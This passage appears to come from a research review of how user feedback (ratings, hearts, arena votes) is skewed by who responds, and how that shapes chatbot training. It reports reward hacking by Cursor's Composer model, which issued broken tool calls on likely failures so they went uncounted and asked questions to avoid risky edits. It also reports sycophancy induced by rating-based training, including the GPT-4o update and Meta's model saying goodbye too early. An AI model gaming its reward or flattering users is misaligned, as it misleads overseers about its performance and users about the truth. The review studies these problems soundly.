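Shi and colleagues conclude that users are more likely to give feedback when they are dissatisfied. Counts of positive and negative feedback alone cannot establish this, because nobody knows how the users who gave no feedback felt. Suppose that 1,000 conversations contain 100 complaints and 40 thank-yous. If 200 of the users were dissatisfied and 800 were satisfied, half of the dissatisfied users gave feedback and only 5% of the satisfied ones did. But the same counts could come from 700 dissatisfied users and 300 satisfied ones. In that case, about 14% of the dissatisfied users and 13% of the satisfied ones gave feedback, so satisfaction made almost no difference.

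There is still good reason to expect complaints to be overrepresented. In the sample that people labelled, half of the dissatisfied messages asked the chatbot to revise its answer. Someone who wants a better answer has to say what was wrong with the first one, while someone who is happy with it can leave. A developer who trains on follow-up messages will therefore hear mostly from people whose answers failed. Pressing a heart doesn't get the user a better answer, and because a heart can only be positive, a developer who trains on hearts will hear only from people who were pleased.

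The amount of feedback found also depends on what researchers count as feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) relabelled a set of about 75 conversations and found 227 pieces of feedback, where an earlier team had marked 107. It also found that WildChat users gave feedback more often than users in that set at every stage of a conversation. The paper describes such feedback as a noisy learning signal.

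Some users may stay silent because they cannot judge the answer. *Feedback by Design* (2026) identifies four barriers to useful feedback, including verifiability. A person who asks about a drug interaction may have no way to check the reply, so a lack of complaints about medical answers is weak evidence that the answers were right. In the same study, an interface designed to lower the barriers drew more feedback, and more specific feedback, than ordinary ChatGPT.

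People who stop using a product also stop giving feedback on it, so over time a larger share of the feedback comes from people the product suits. Nam and colleagues compared developers' tone in one four-week period with whether they came back in the next four weeks. Those who did not return had been more negative on average, although the correlation was weak (0.15). The study left out anyone who had made ten or fewer requests, so it missed people who tried the assistant briefly and gave up.

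### Volunteers on comparison sites

People visit Chatbot Arena to compare models, so votes are much more common there than ratings are in an ordinary chatbot. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 people by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. Voting jumped whenever the site added models or updated its rankings, which suggests that many voters follow AI news.

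Little else is known about the voters. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, describe them as leaning towards software developers, but they did not measure this and have only indirect evidence for it. For example, a sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

The languages that voters use are easier to track, and they have changed quickly. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian went from 1% to 15.7% between April 2023 and December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, but fell back to 6.2% by January 2025. A new feature can therefore bring in a missing group, which may later leave. While these voters are there, they mostly judge answers to their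 own prompts rather than to English speakers' prompts.

The French government's site, compar:IA, was meant to reach a more general public. It requires no account, avoids technical terms in its explanations and doesn't pay users. Between October 2024 and February 2026, it had more than 300,000 visitors and collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, according to *compar:IA*. About 89% of the prompts were in French.

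The site's visitors are still far from representative of French chatbot users. They tend to be already interested in AI or digital tools, and the site's promotion through schools and universities reinforces this. Science, technology and education account for 32% of prompts, while food and cooking account for 2.5% and health for 3.2%. Because the site publishes its conversations, people are reluctant to enter anything confidential or related to their work. The site also withholds from its public dataset the roughly 5% of conversations in which a filter detects personal data, along with their votes. This could exclude, for example, the vote of a grieving user who mentions a dead parent by name.

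Because compar:IA collects no information on age, occupation or education, nobody can weight the votes to match the population. A national digital-skills programme has added the site to its lessons, and the organisers expect more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026, several times the number of visitors it had in its first 16 months. If the rankings shift that year, it will be unclear from the data whether the models changed or the voters became younger. Even an optional question about age would help to separate the two, and the organisers are considering such questions.

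### Which answers the voters see

The operator of a comparison site decides which models answer, and Chatbot Arena has not always sampled them equally. By early 2024, according to the paper *Chatbot Arena*, the site was deliberately showing pairs of similar strength more often, because close contests need more votes to settle. This need not bias a ranking, since the Bradley–Terry model accounts for each opponent's strength.

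Singh and colleagues found inequalities that this purpose did not explain. In early 2025, Google's and OpenAI's most frequently shown models each appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 30%. The site had also stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, usually without announcing it.

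Retiring models makes old and new votes hard to combine. Suppose the site retires a model while most prompts are in English, and many Russian speakers then join. They never judge the retired model, so its score still reflects the earlier voters. The Bradley–Terry model can link it to newer models through shared opponents, but this assumes the newcomers would have ranked it as the earlier voters did.

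Companies can also choose which results the public sees. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions of Meta's models on the site before one release. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits partly from luck. If 27 equally good versions had scores with a random error of 10 points, the highest-scoring one would on average look about 20 points better than it was. More votes for each version would reduce this error, but would not stop a company from choosing the version that best suits the site's voters.

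Training on the site's data can have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on mixtures with 0%, 30% and 70% Chatbot Arena data. GPT-4o then judged each copy against another company's model on 500 difficult prompts from the site, and the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the large gain on the site's prompts did not extend to general knowledge. Because a language model did the judging, the experiment did not measure how much people would have liked the new answers.

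Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and began the investigation after noticing that the site rarely showed Cohere's model. This is a reason to read their recommendations with care, but much of their evidence comes from public records that others can check.

### Voters who become harder to please

Even if the same people keep responding, their standards may change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this with 1.26 million votes cast on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. They used only contests between models that had not changed, such as dated versions that a company had promised not to alter. Voters could choose one of the two answers, declare a tie, or say that both were bad.

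When voters compared the same two unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month and averaged 17% over the whole period. The share rose for all 14 pairs that voters compared often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Part of the rise came from newcomers, who were harsher from their first vote than earlier newcomers had been. But individual voters also became harsher, by about 1.9 points a month.

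The ranking of the models was much more stable. In 2024, voters rejected more pairs of answers as the period went on, but when they picked a winner, they chose the stronger model just as often at the end as at the start.

To check whether harder prompts could explain the trend, Chen and colleagues compared prompts with the same language, subject and difficulty labels, and the trend persisted. They did not have the prompts themselves, so voters' questions may have become harder in ways the labels missed. They also identified voters by internet address, which several people in a household or office may share. The rise among newcomers does not depend on following the same person over time, but it could also have occurred because later newcomers were more demanding kinds of people.

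If standards rise like this elsewhere, they affect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings more than comparisons. A user who gave an answer a thumbs-up in 2023 might give the same answer a thumbs-down a year later. A developer who combined old and new ratings to enlarge a dataset would then mix two standards, and could mistake a company's older answers for better ones. On Chatbot Arena as a whole, the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, so the rejection rate alone would not have shown that models had improved. A typical model from the later month would have beaten a typical model from the earlier one 78% of the time.

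A developer could correct for this by continuing to show users some answers from an unchanged model. Chen and colleagues found that the trend in other models' contests predicted most of the trend in each model's own contests. Subtracting the other models' trend reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

The reasons people give feedback can change as well. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable users may have started rating conversations.

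Another possibility is that the model improved, which gave users fewer other reasons to rate conversations. Suppose that each month users rate 50 worrying conversations and 950 others, which they rate mostly because of simple mistakes. The worrying conversations make up 5% of the ratings. If a better model halves the number of other ratings, their share rises to 9.5%, even though the number of worrying conversations has not changed. Sharma and colleagues could not tell how much each explanation contributed.

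### What Meta's model learned from hearts

Han and colleagues chose hearts as a training signal partly because they correlated with continued use. New users whose share of hearted answers on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. For example, their chance of returning would be about 42% instead of 40%. The correlation was slightly weaker for thumbs-up. But people who already enjoy chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often, so the correlation does not show that answers designed to attract hearts make users stay.

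Hearts were concentrated in conversations involving companionship, recommendations or personal writing. A reward model trained on them predicted hearts well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users actually gave hearts. The score is therefore useful for forecasting the behavior of users who give hearts, but it provides no evidence about those who never do.

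Han and colleagues also saw two weaknesses in the reward model's scores. The model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes scored justified refusals too low, because users rarely give a heart to a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped with refusals. The team left most of the data unfiltered and relied on the separate safety signal to compensate.

The live test compared three models: one trained without hearts, one trained with hearts weighted at 0.1, and one with hearts weighted at 0.3. Each model answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. The other scores in the table come from fixed sets of test prompts.

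| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% |

Only gaps between reward scores matter, so the 4% and 16% losses of helpfulness that Han and colleagues report mean little as percentages. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the larger loss, a fall of 0.25 in the score, means that expert annotators would prefer the answer from the model that gave hearts the higher weight to the original model's answer about 44% of the time. With the lower weight, they would prefer the new model's answer about 48% of the time. Safety became slightly worse with both weights.

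The gains in hearts are small in absolute terms. At a rate of 0.1%, a million prompts bring about 1,000 hearts, compared with about 1,100 and 1,280 for the two trained models. The researchers' significance test treats every prompt as independent, although one enthusiastic user can give many hearts. If this clustering made the results a fifth more variable than the test assumes, the 9.7% gain would no longer be statistically significant. The 28% gain would remain significant unless the results were about nine times as variable.

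Training mainly changed the model's tone. Its answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but stayed about the same length. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which had already supplied many of the hearts. People who wanted help with a spreadsheet got the new tone too, because the same model answers them.

The model trained most heavily on heart reactions also started saying goodbye too early. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and the model answered each message with a farewell. Both models trained on heart reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original model.

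Farewells became a problem when the other clusters did not, partly because of how the training compares answers. The reward model compares four answers the model writes to the same prompt, so the model cannot raise its score by turning a question about spreadsheets into one about relationships. It can, however, make any conversation sound as if it is ending, which is when users often give hearts. With more hearts from the same users, training would only capture this pattern more precisely. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, which should rule out a goodbye in the middle of a task.

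### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

A week after releasing the sycophantic update, OpenAI published its account of it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had decided the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

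Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests. The results were generally good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and their patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

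OpenAI has direct knowledge of these events, which were its own actions, but it is more cautious about what caused the sycophancy. The update combined a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to the model's memory of past chats and the use of more recent data, among other things. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believed that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs signal had probably amplified the shift. It did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, which would have measured that signal's contribution.

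A hypothetical calculation shows how a useful signal can cause this problem. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest review of a business plan 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering review 0.8 higher. If the primary signal has 70% of the weight and thumbs have 30%, the honest review leads by 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.11. With a 60/40 split, the flattering review leads by 0.02, so a small change in weights reverses which review the model learns to prefer.

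Whether a wider pool of raters would have helped depends on why the figure is 0.8. If people who enjoy flattery press thumbs-up more often than other users, adding ratings from the others might lower the figure to 0.5, and the honest review would lead again, by 0.10, even with the 60:40 split. But if most people prefer the flattering review, which laboratory experiments on agreement can test, more raters would only confirm the 0.8. OpenAI's account does not show which is true. Its trial on users could not show this either, because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs ratings that had helped train the model.

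Among other remedies, OpenAI said that it would test for sycophancy before releases and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to let some users interested in giving feedback try certain models early. These volunteers are likely to be more engaged than the average user, so their ratings would be a poor estimate of how many people will like a model. They could still help find problems, because a volunteer who reports that the chatbot praised a terrible idea has found a fault even if that volunteer is unlike most users.

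### Coding assistants that learn from live use

Coding assistants can learn from what users do with an answer as well as from what they say about it. Cursor described in a post how it trains its Composer model on live responses (Daily Dose of Data Science, a machine-learning site, dates the post to March 2026). One measure is whether the assistant's edits stay in the user's code. This includes users who never press a feedback button, because deleting a bad edit also counts as feedback.

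Jackson and colleagues report that in a live test of the method, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. They also describe two ways the model learned to avoid bad scores. To read a file or run a command, Composer has to issue an instruction in a fixed format. The training system originally discarded any example in which the instruction was invalid. Composer learned to issue invalid instructions on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it.

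Here the model, not its users, caused the selection. Suppose it would succeed at 70 of 100 tasks and fail at 30. If it issues a broken instruction on 20 of the 30, the system records 70 successes in 80 tasks, and the success rate appears to rise from 70% to 87.5%, though the developers' experience has not improved. With ten times as many users, the figure would still be 87.5%. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken instructions as failures.

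In the other case, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. The team was monitoring how often the model edited code, noticed a drop, and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch than simulations do, since people trying to get work done will not tolerate them for long. That is plausible for a broken edit, which a developer soon notices, but the team caught the problem with clarifying questions through monitoring. Flattery would be harder to catch either way, because users may welcome it.

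Acceptance rates call for similar caution. Cursor has another model, Tab, which suggests code as the user types. According to a summary by ZenML, a software company, training on live feedback led Tab to show 21% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Users still benefited because they had fewer unwanted suggestions to ignore. But the new feedback data contains no reactions to the suggestions Tab withheld, some of which users might have accepted.

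Live feedback has not replaced other training. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor trained a later model, Composer 2.5, using reinforcement learning in a simulated version of its product. Every task in a simulation can receive a score, so training does not depend on users choosing to respond. But Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

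### What silent users could add

Meta randomly assigned users to different models, so it could show that training on heart reactions caused users to give more of them. To find out whose preferences those reactions represent, a company would also have to survey a random sample of users and compare their answers with the ratings users give unprompted.

Without such a comparison, ratings alone are almost no evidence of what the average user thinks. Suppose users rate 0.6% of answers, as at Google, and 70% of the ratings are positive. If everyone who gave no rating was dissatisfied, the share of satisfied users is 0.4%. If they were all satisfied, it is 99.8%. Neither extreme is likely, but the ratings are consistent with any share in between. Doubling the number of ratings only narrows the range to 0.8% to 99.6%.

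*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback for Large Language Model Quality* (2026) estimated how large the error might be in practice by simulating users whose willingness to rate depended on the topic and on how they felt about the answer. The plain average of their ratings missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. These figures depend on response rates that the researchers chose. A company could replace those rates with real ones if it had surveyed some of the users who left no rating.

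Now suppose a company asks 1,000 randomly chosen users about the last answer they received, 400 reply, and 60% of the replies are positive. Apart from sampling error, the true share of users with a positive opinion must lie between 24% and 84%. This range is still wide, but calculating it requires no assumptions about the 600 who did not reply. The company can narrow it further with records it has for all 1,000 users. If those who did not reply had conversations of similar length and returned as often as those who did, it is more reasonable to assume that their opinions were similar too.

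When users are asked for feedback also matters. In Sharma and colleagues' data, conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Those in which users had acted against their own values, often with signs of regret, got a much lower share. A user who still believes a false claim has no reason to complain about it, so asking more people at the end of the chat would bring in more satisfied answers. The company might learn more by asking the same people again a few weeks later.

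## Laboratory experiments on preferences that most raters share

If most people enjoy flattery, hearing from silent users will only confirm it. The argument that a wider pool cannot correct such preferences runs as follows:

- A wider pool averages out errors that differ from person to person.
- Some errors point the same way in nearly everyone.
- A wider pool therefore leaves those errors in place and makes the result look more certain.

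"Error" here means the gap between what people choose when they read two answers and what they would choose if they knew how each would serve them. It does not mean preference bias. Experiments can measure part of this gap because researchers assign each person a kind of answer and can then compare the ratings with the results.

### How a shared error survives a larger pool

Suppose 60% of people choose the flattering review of a business plan, but only 40% would choose it if they knew how the plan would turn out. If random samples of 100 and 10,000 people both give 60%, the larger sample cuts the margin of error from about 10 points to 1, but its result is still 20 points above the informed share of 40%. Meng's identity would show no error, because it compares respondents with the population on the same question.

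*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) discusses another error that raters may share, the effect of stressful working conditions on their judgement. The effects of stress average out if they differ in direction from rater to rater, but not if most raters shift the same way. Correlated errors also make extra raters less useful. By a standard formula, n raters whose errors have a correlation of c are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent raters. At c = 0.05, 100 raters are equivalent to about 17 independent ones, and 10,000 to about 20.

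Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis and have no new data on raters. Recruiting people who work under other conditions could also fix the problem they describe. A preference for agreement would be harder to correct that way if people everywhere share it.

### Ratings of sycophantic advice

Sharma, Tong and colleagues provided early evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which analysed existing preference data. Raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers accounted for truthfulness and other qualities.

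Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about personal conduct. They first gave 11 models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, three sets of prompts. On 3,027 requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 48% more often than people did. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, in all of which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models also endorsed the action in 47% of 6,560 statements about harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

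The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 English-speaking participants in the United States. In two, people imagined being in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic version, in points on seven-point scales.

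| Experiment | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying tone | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, varying stated source | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

People also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. A warm, human-like tone did not change the effect on their judgement. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not reduce its influence on them. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

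The harm is easiest to establish for the imagined conflicts, where outsiders had judged the person to be in the wrong. In the live chats, some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also measured intentions shortly after the conversation, not what later happened to the relationships.

These results support the claim that agreement gets higher ratings on average, but not that nearly everyone prefers it. Each participant saw only one version, so a gain of half a point could mean that everyone liked the sycophantic answer half a point more, or that a quarter of people liked it two points more and the rest didn't care. If ratings were roughly normally distributed, the margin of error for the live chats implies that a random participant from the sycophantic group gave a higher quality rating than one from the other group only about 59% of the time.

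Cheng and colleagues found no personal trait, including age, gender and personality, that significantly changed how much sycophancy raised the ratings. But the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences. If the effect in the live chats had been 0.3 points for half the participants and 0.6 for the other half, a test would probably not have detected the difference.

The researchers also dropped the idea of including a neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The ratings therefore compare approval with disapproval, not flattery with a balanced answer.

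### More flattery than people reward

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth had no special instructions.

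In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pushed each version towards a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended up correct 82% of the time, the unmodified model 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%. Yet participants rated the accuracy-first version less respectful than any other and gave it 3.8 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.4 for the unmodified model.

Neither sycophantic version got significantly better ratings than the unmodified model. The unmodified model already matched the user's stated view on 72% to 80% of questions in three tests, so people may stop giving higher ratings for agreement beyond a certain point. If so, training on user ratings would make a blunt model more agreeable but might not change an agreeable one much.

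The instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so participants may have given the accuracy-first version low ratings partly because of how it expressed disagreement. They also never rated the answers from the accuracy test, so the study does not show that anyone knowingly preferred a wrong answer.

### Better work, lower ratings

People may also rate an assistant lower for making them work harder. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), from Microsoft Research, tested a writing assistant with added support meant to make writers reflect on their own thinking. Their essays improved, but they found the work harder and rated the assistant less helpful.

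A language model scored the essays on seven qualities. Those scores would be weak evidence if the model were simply biased toward the style that the support produced, so the researchers also had people rate 107 of the essays. The human and model scores correlated only moderately (0.66), but both were higher for the essays written with the extra support, and the gap was wider in the human scores.

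A developer who trained on the helpfulness ratings would learn to remove the feature that improved the essays. Adding more writers who felt the same effort would strengthen that signal. But the ratings can also reflect a reasonable preference, since someone who needs a passable memo by noon may prefer an easier tool even if the memo is slightly worse.

Programmers may show the same pattern. *It's Complicated* (2026), a study of feedback in a programming course, cites an experiment in which participants preferred explanations from standard GPT-4o, although they fixed errors faster with explanations from a specially trained model.

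### When training strengthens agreement

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters' preference for agreement makes the trained model more sycophantic only under a certain condition. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive that condition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief and divide the model's possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

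In an idealised version of reinforcement learning, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training pursues reward. It follows that

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (average e^(βr) of agreeing answers / average e^(βr) of correcting answers)

Agreement increases if that ratio is above 1. When training is weak, this comes down to whether agreeing answers have the higher average reward.

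Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correction, which gives a reward gap of 0.41. Training raises agreement to 27% at β = 1, 65% at β = 5 and 94% at β = 10. If only 45% of raters preferred the agreeing answer, training at β = 5 would reduce agreement to 8%. The number of raters does not appear in the formula, so a wider pool helps here only if it brings the share who prefer agreement below half.

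With more than two answers, a simple majority is not enough to predict whether training increases or reduces agreement. Suppose there is one correcting answer and ten equally likely agreeing ones. Raters prefer nine of the ten to the correction by 55% to 45%, but 95% prefer the correction to the tenth, which is grossly flattering. The agreeing answers then have a lower average reward than the correction, so very light training reduces agreement. Stronger training increases it, because the model drops the tenth answer and keeps producing the other nine.

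Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a mistaken belief to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

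The feedback behind these reward models was therefore good enough to favour correction on most of the factual questions. This counts against the strongest form of the shared-error argument, which *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) states as "No amount of preference data can eliminate this problem". More data can reduce the problem if the labels do not reflect the raters' shared taste. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) added artificial comparisons in which the answer containing flattery, padding or another superficial feature was labelled worse. Their reward model then disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. But the researchers chose those labels themselves, so the improvement did not come from asking more people.

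Shapira and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with the user, just large enough to stop agreement from rising. In the example with a 60% majority, the penalty would be 0.41. They did not test the penalty in training. To use it, a developer would need a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement with them.

### People who judge their own conversations

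Shapira and colleagues suspect that feedback is more biased when people rate answers to their own prompts. A man who believes that a coin dropped from a skyscraper can kill a pedestrian will tend to favour an answer that says so. A stranger rating the same answers may not share the belief and has no stake in being right. If this is correct, people may share a preference for answers that agree with them, and having them rate other people's conversations would remove some of the error without enlarging the pool of raters.

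The conjecture is untested, but Bharadwaj and colleagues' results are consistent with it. They wrote 100 prompts that expressed an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy, and paired an ordinary answer to each with a more sycophantic rewrite. Annotators, who had not written the prompts, chose the rewrite only about half the time. Language models acting as judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time, so replacing human raters with AI judges may make a model more sycophantic.

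With only 100 pairs, the human share could easily be 10 points higher or lower. The rewrites may also have been too gushing. One told the user that exercise promotes health, "just as your insightful question suggests", which some people will find irritating whether or not they asked the question.

### Judgements that are not settled preferences

The shared-error argument depends on raters having preferences to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many do not. They draw on decades of survey research. In some studies, people gave nearly random answers when researchers repeated a political question months later. In others, people chose differently when researchers described a treatment as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate".

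When people choose between two options, random answers pull the recorded share toward 50%. Suppose 80% of people with a settled view prefer answer A, but half of all raters have no view and pick at random. The recorded share is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65%, and the fitted reward gap is 0.62 instead of 1.39. With a thousand times as many raters, the gap would still be 0.62. Answer A still gets the higher reward, but other signals are more likely to outweigh the smaller gap when the developer combines them with the reward.

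Inconsistent answers can also lean in one direction. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

Removing those inconsistent raters does not necessarily bring the result closer to the population's view. If they tend to be older, less educated or less fluent in the language, the filter also removes the kinds of people the developer wanted to include. Some results will reverse because the vote was close, and removing any other group of raters might have reversed them too. A developer could instead ask people the same question twice and give less weight to topics on which many change their answers.

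Consistency is also a limited test. Two raters would both pass if one always took "helpful" to mean informative and the other always took it to mean comforting, even though they would be answering different questions. A rater who always prefers flattery would also pass.

### Differences between tasks, groups and cultures

A wider pool of users or a different set of tasks could still help if the taste for agreement and ease varies. The clearest evidence is of variation between tasks. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people were more satisfied with an assistant that asked clarifying questions (5.3 out of 7, against 4.9) and felt less need to double-check its answers. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), people doing a time-critical task rated the assistant helpful in 92.9% of scenes when its alerts left them to work out some references, compared with 83.8% for people whose assistant spelled things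 out. Those who had to work out references did not find the task more demanding.

One possible explanation is that people accept extra effort when they see its benefit before they rate. A traveller can see that a plan fits the dates they gave, but a writer cannot easily see that an essay would have scored lower without the extra work.

Experts seem to dislike criticism too. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports on 38 sessions in which researchers, who are used to peer review, received AI reviews of their own papers. The harsher or more nitpicking they found a review, the less helpful they rated it. They also judged the weaknesses section the least accurate, so some of the low ratings may have been deserved.

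The experiments on sycophancy did not compare cultures. Naveed and Fain recruited only in the United States, as did Cheng and colleagues, who warn that their results may not hold where social norms differ substantially. Raghunath and colleagues studied participants in Bangalore, who favoured familiar but unnecessary treatments over sound advice, but that experiment tested expectations about medicine, not flattery.

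If the users added to the feedback pool also prefer flattery, but less strongly, they would shrink its reward advantage without reversing it. Adding silent users with no clear preference would have the same effect.

### Whether to override what users like

A developer who gives less weight to popular answers could be accused of paternalism. Adults may want comfort after a death, or encouragement for a hobby they know they are bad at, and a company has no obvious authority to decide that criticism would be better for them. OpenAI made this kind of decision when it withdrew the GPT-4o update that its trial users had seemed to like.

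The objection is strongest when people know what they are getting, but many of Cheng and colleagues' participants described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it was only repeating their own view. When asked directly what values they wanted in AI, participants in an international survey cited by Naveed and Fain named truthfulness most often. A developer who follows the ratings may therefore override one stated preference in favour of another.

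Letting users choose between a supportive reviewer and a critical one would respect both wishes, provided the labels are honest. It would also help to collect ratings from users who have already seen the results of the advice. If someone still prefers the flattering review after their business has failed, that is a much better reason to respect the preference than a thumbs-up they gave when they first read it.

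## Surveys and datasets that recruited a broader public

The experiments on flattery recruited mostly Americans and compared only a few kinds of answer. Other researchers have asked thousands of people, recruited to resemble whole populations, to rate AI answers on many subjects. These larger datasets let researchers compare the choices of different groups and see how much the ratings depend on who gives them.

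### Ratings from people born in 75 countries

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024) built PRISM, the public dataset that includes the question about South Africa's president. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, which pays people to take part in online studies. In November and December 2023, these participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The participants included a British and an American sample meant to match each country's census on age, gender and ethnicity.

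Each participant first answered a survey about their background and what they wanted from AI. The researchers then asked them to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the model they had rated highest.

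Different groups raised somewhat different topics. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did, and participants from every other region asked about abortion less than Americans did. Kirk and colleagues tested links between personal characteristics and topics, and about 11% were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance. But the groups also had a lot in common. When the researchers clustered very similar prompts, 84% of the clusters were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would produce. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. Prompts shared across groups provide some of the overlap that ordinary chat data often lack.

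The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants from the United States than overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance. Only about 60 participants were born in Asia outside the Middle East, and when Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew random groups of 100 people, no clear order emerged among the top ten models. The ranking also depended on the subject of the conversation. Zephyr, a small open model, did well on controversial topics but not when people could ask about anything, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

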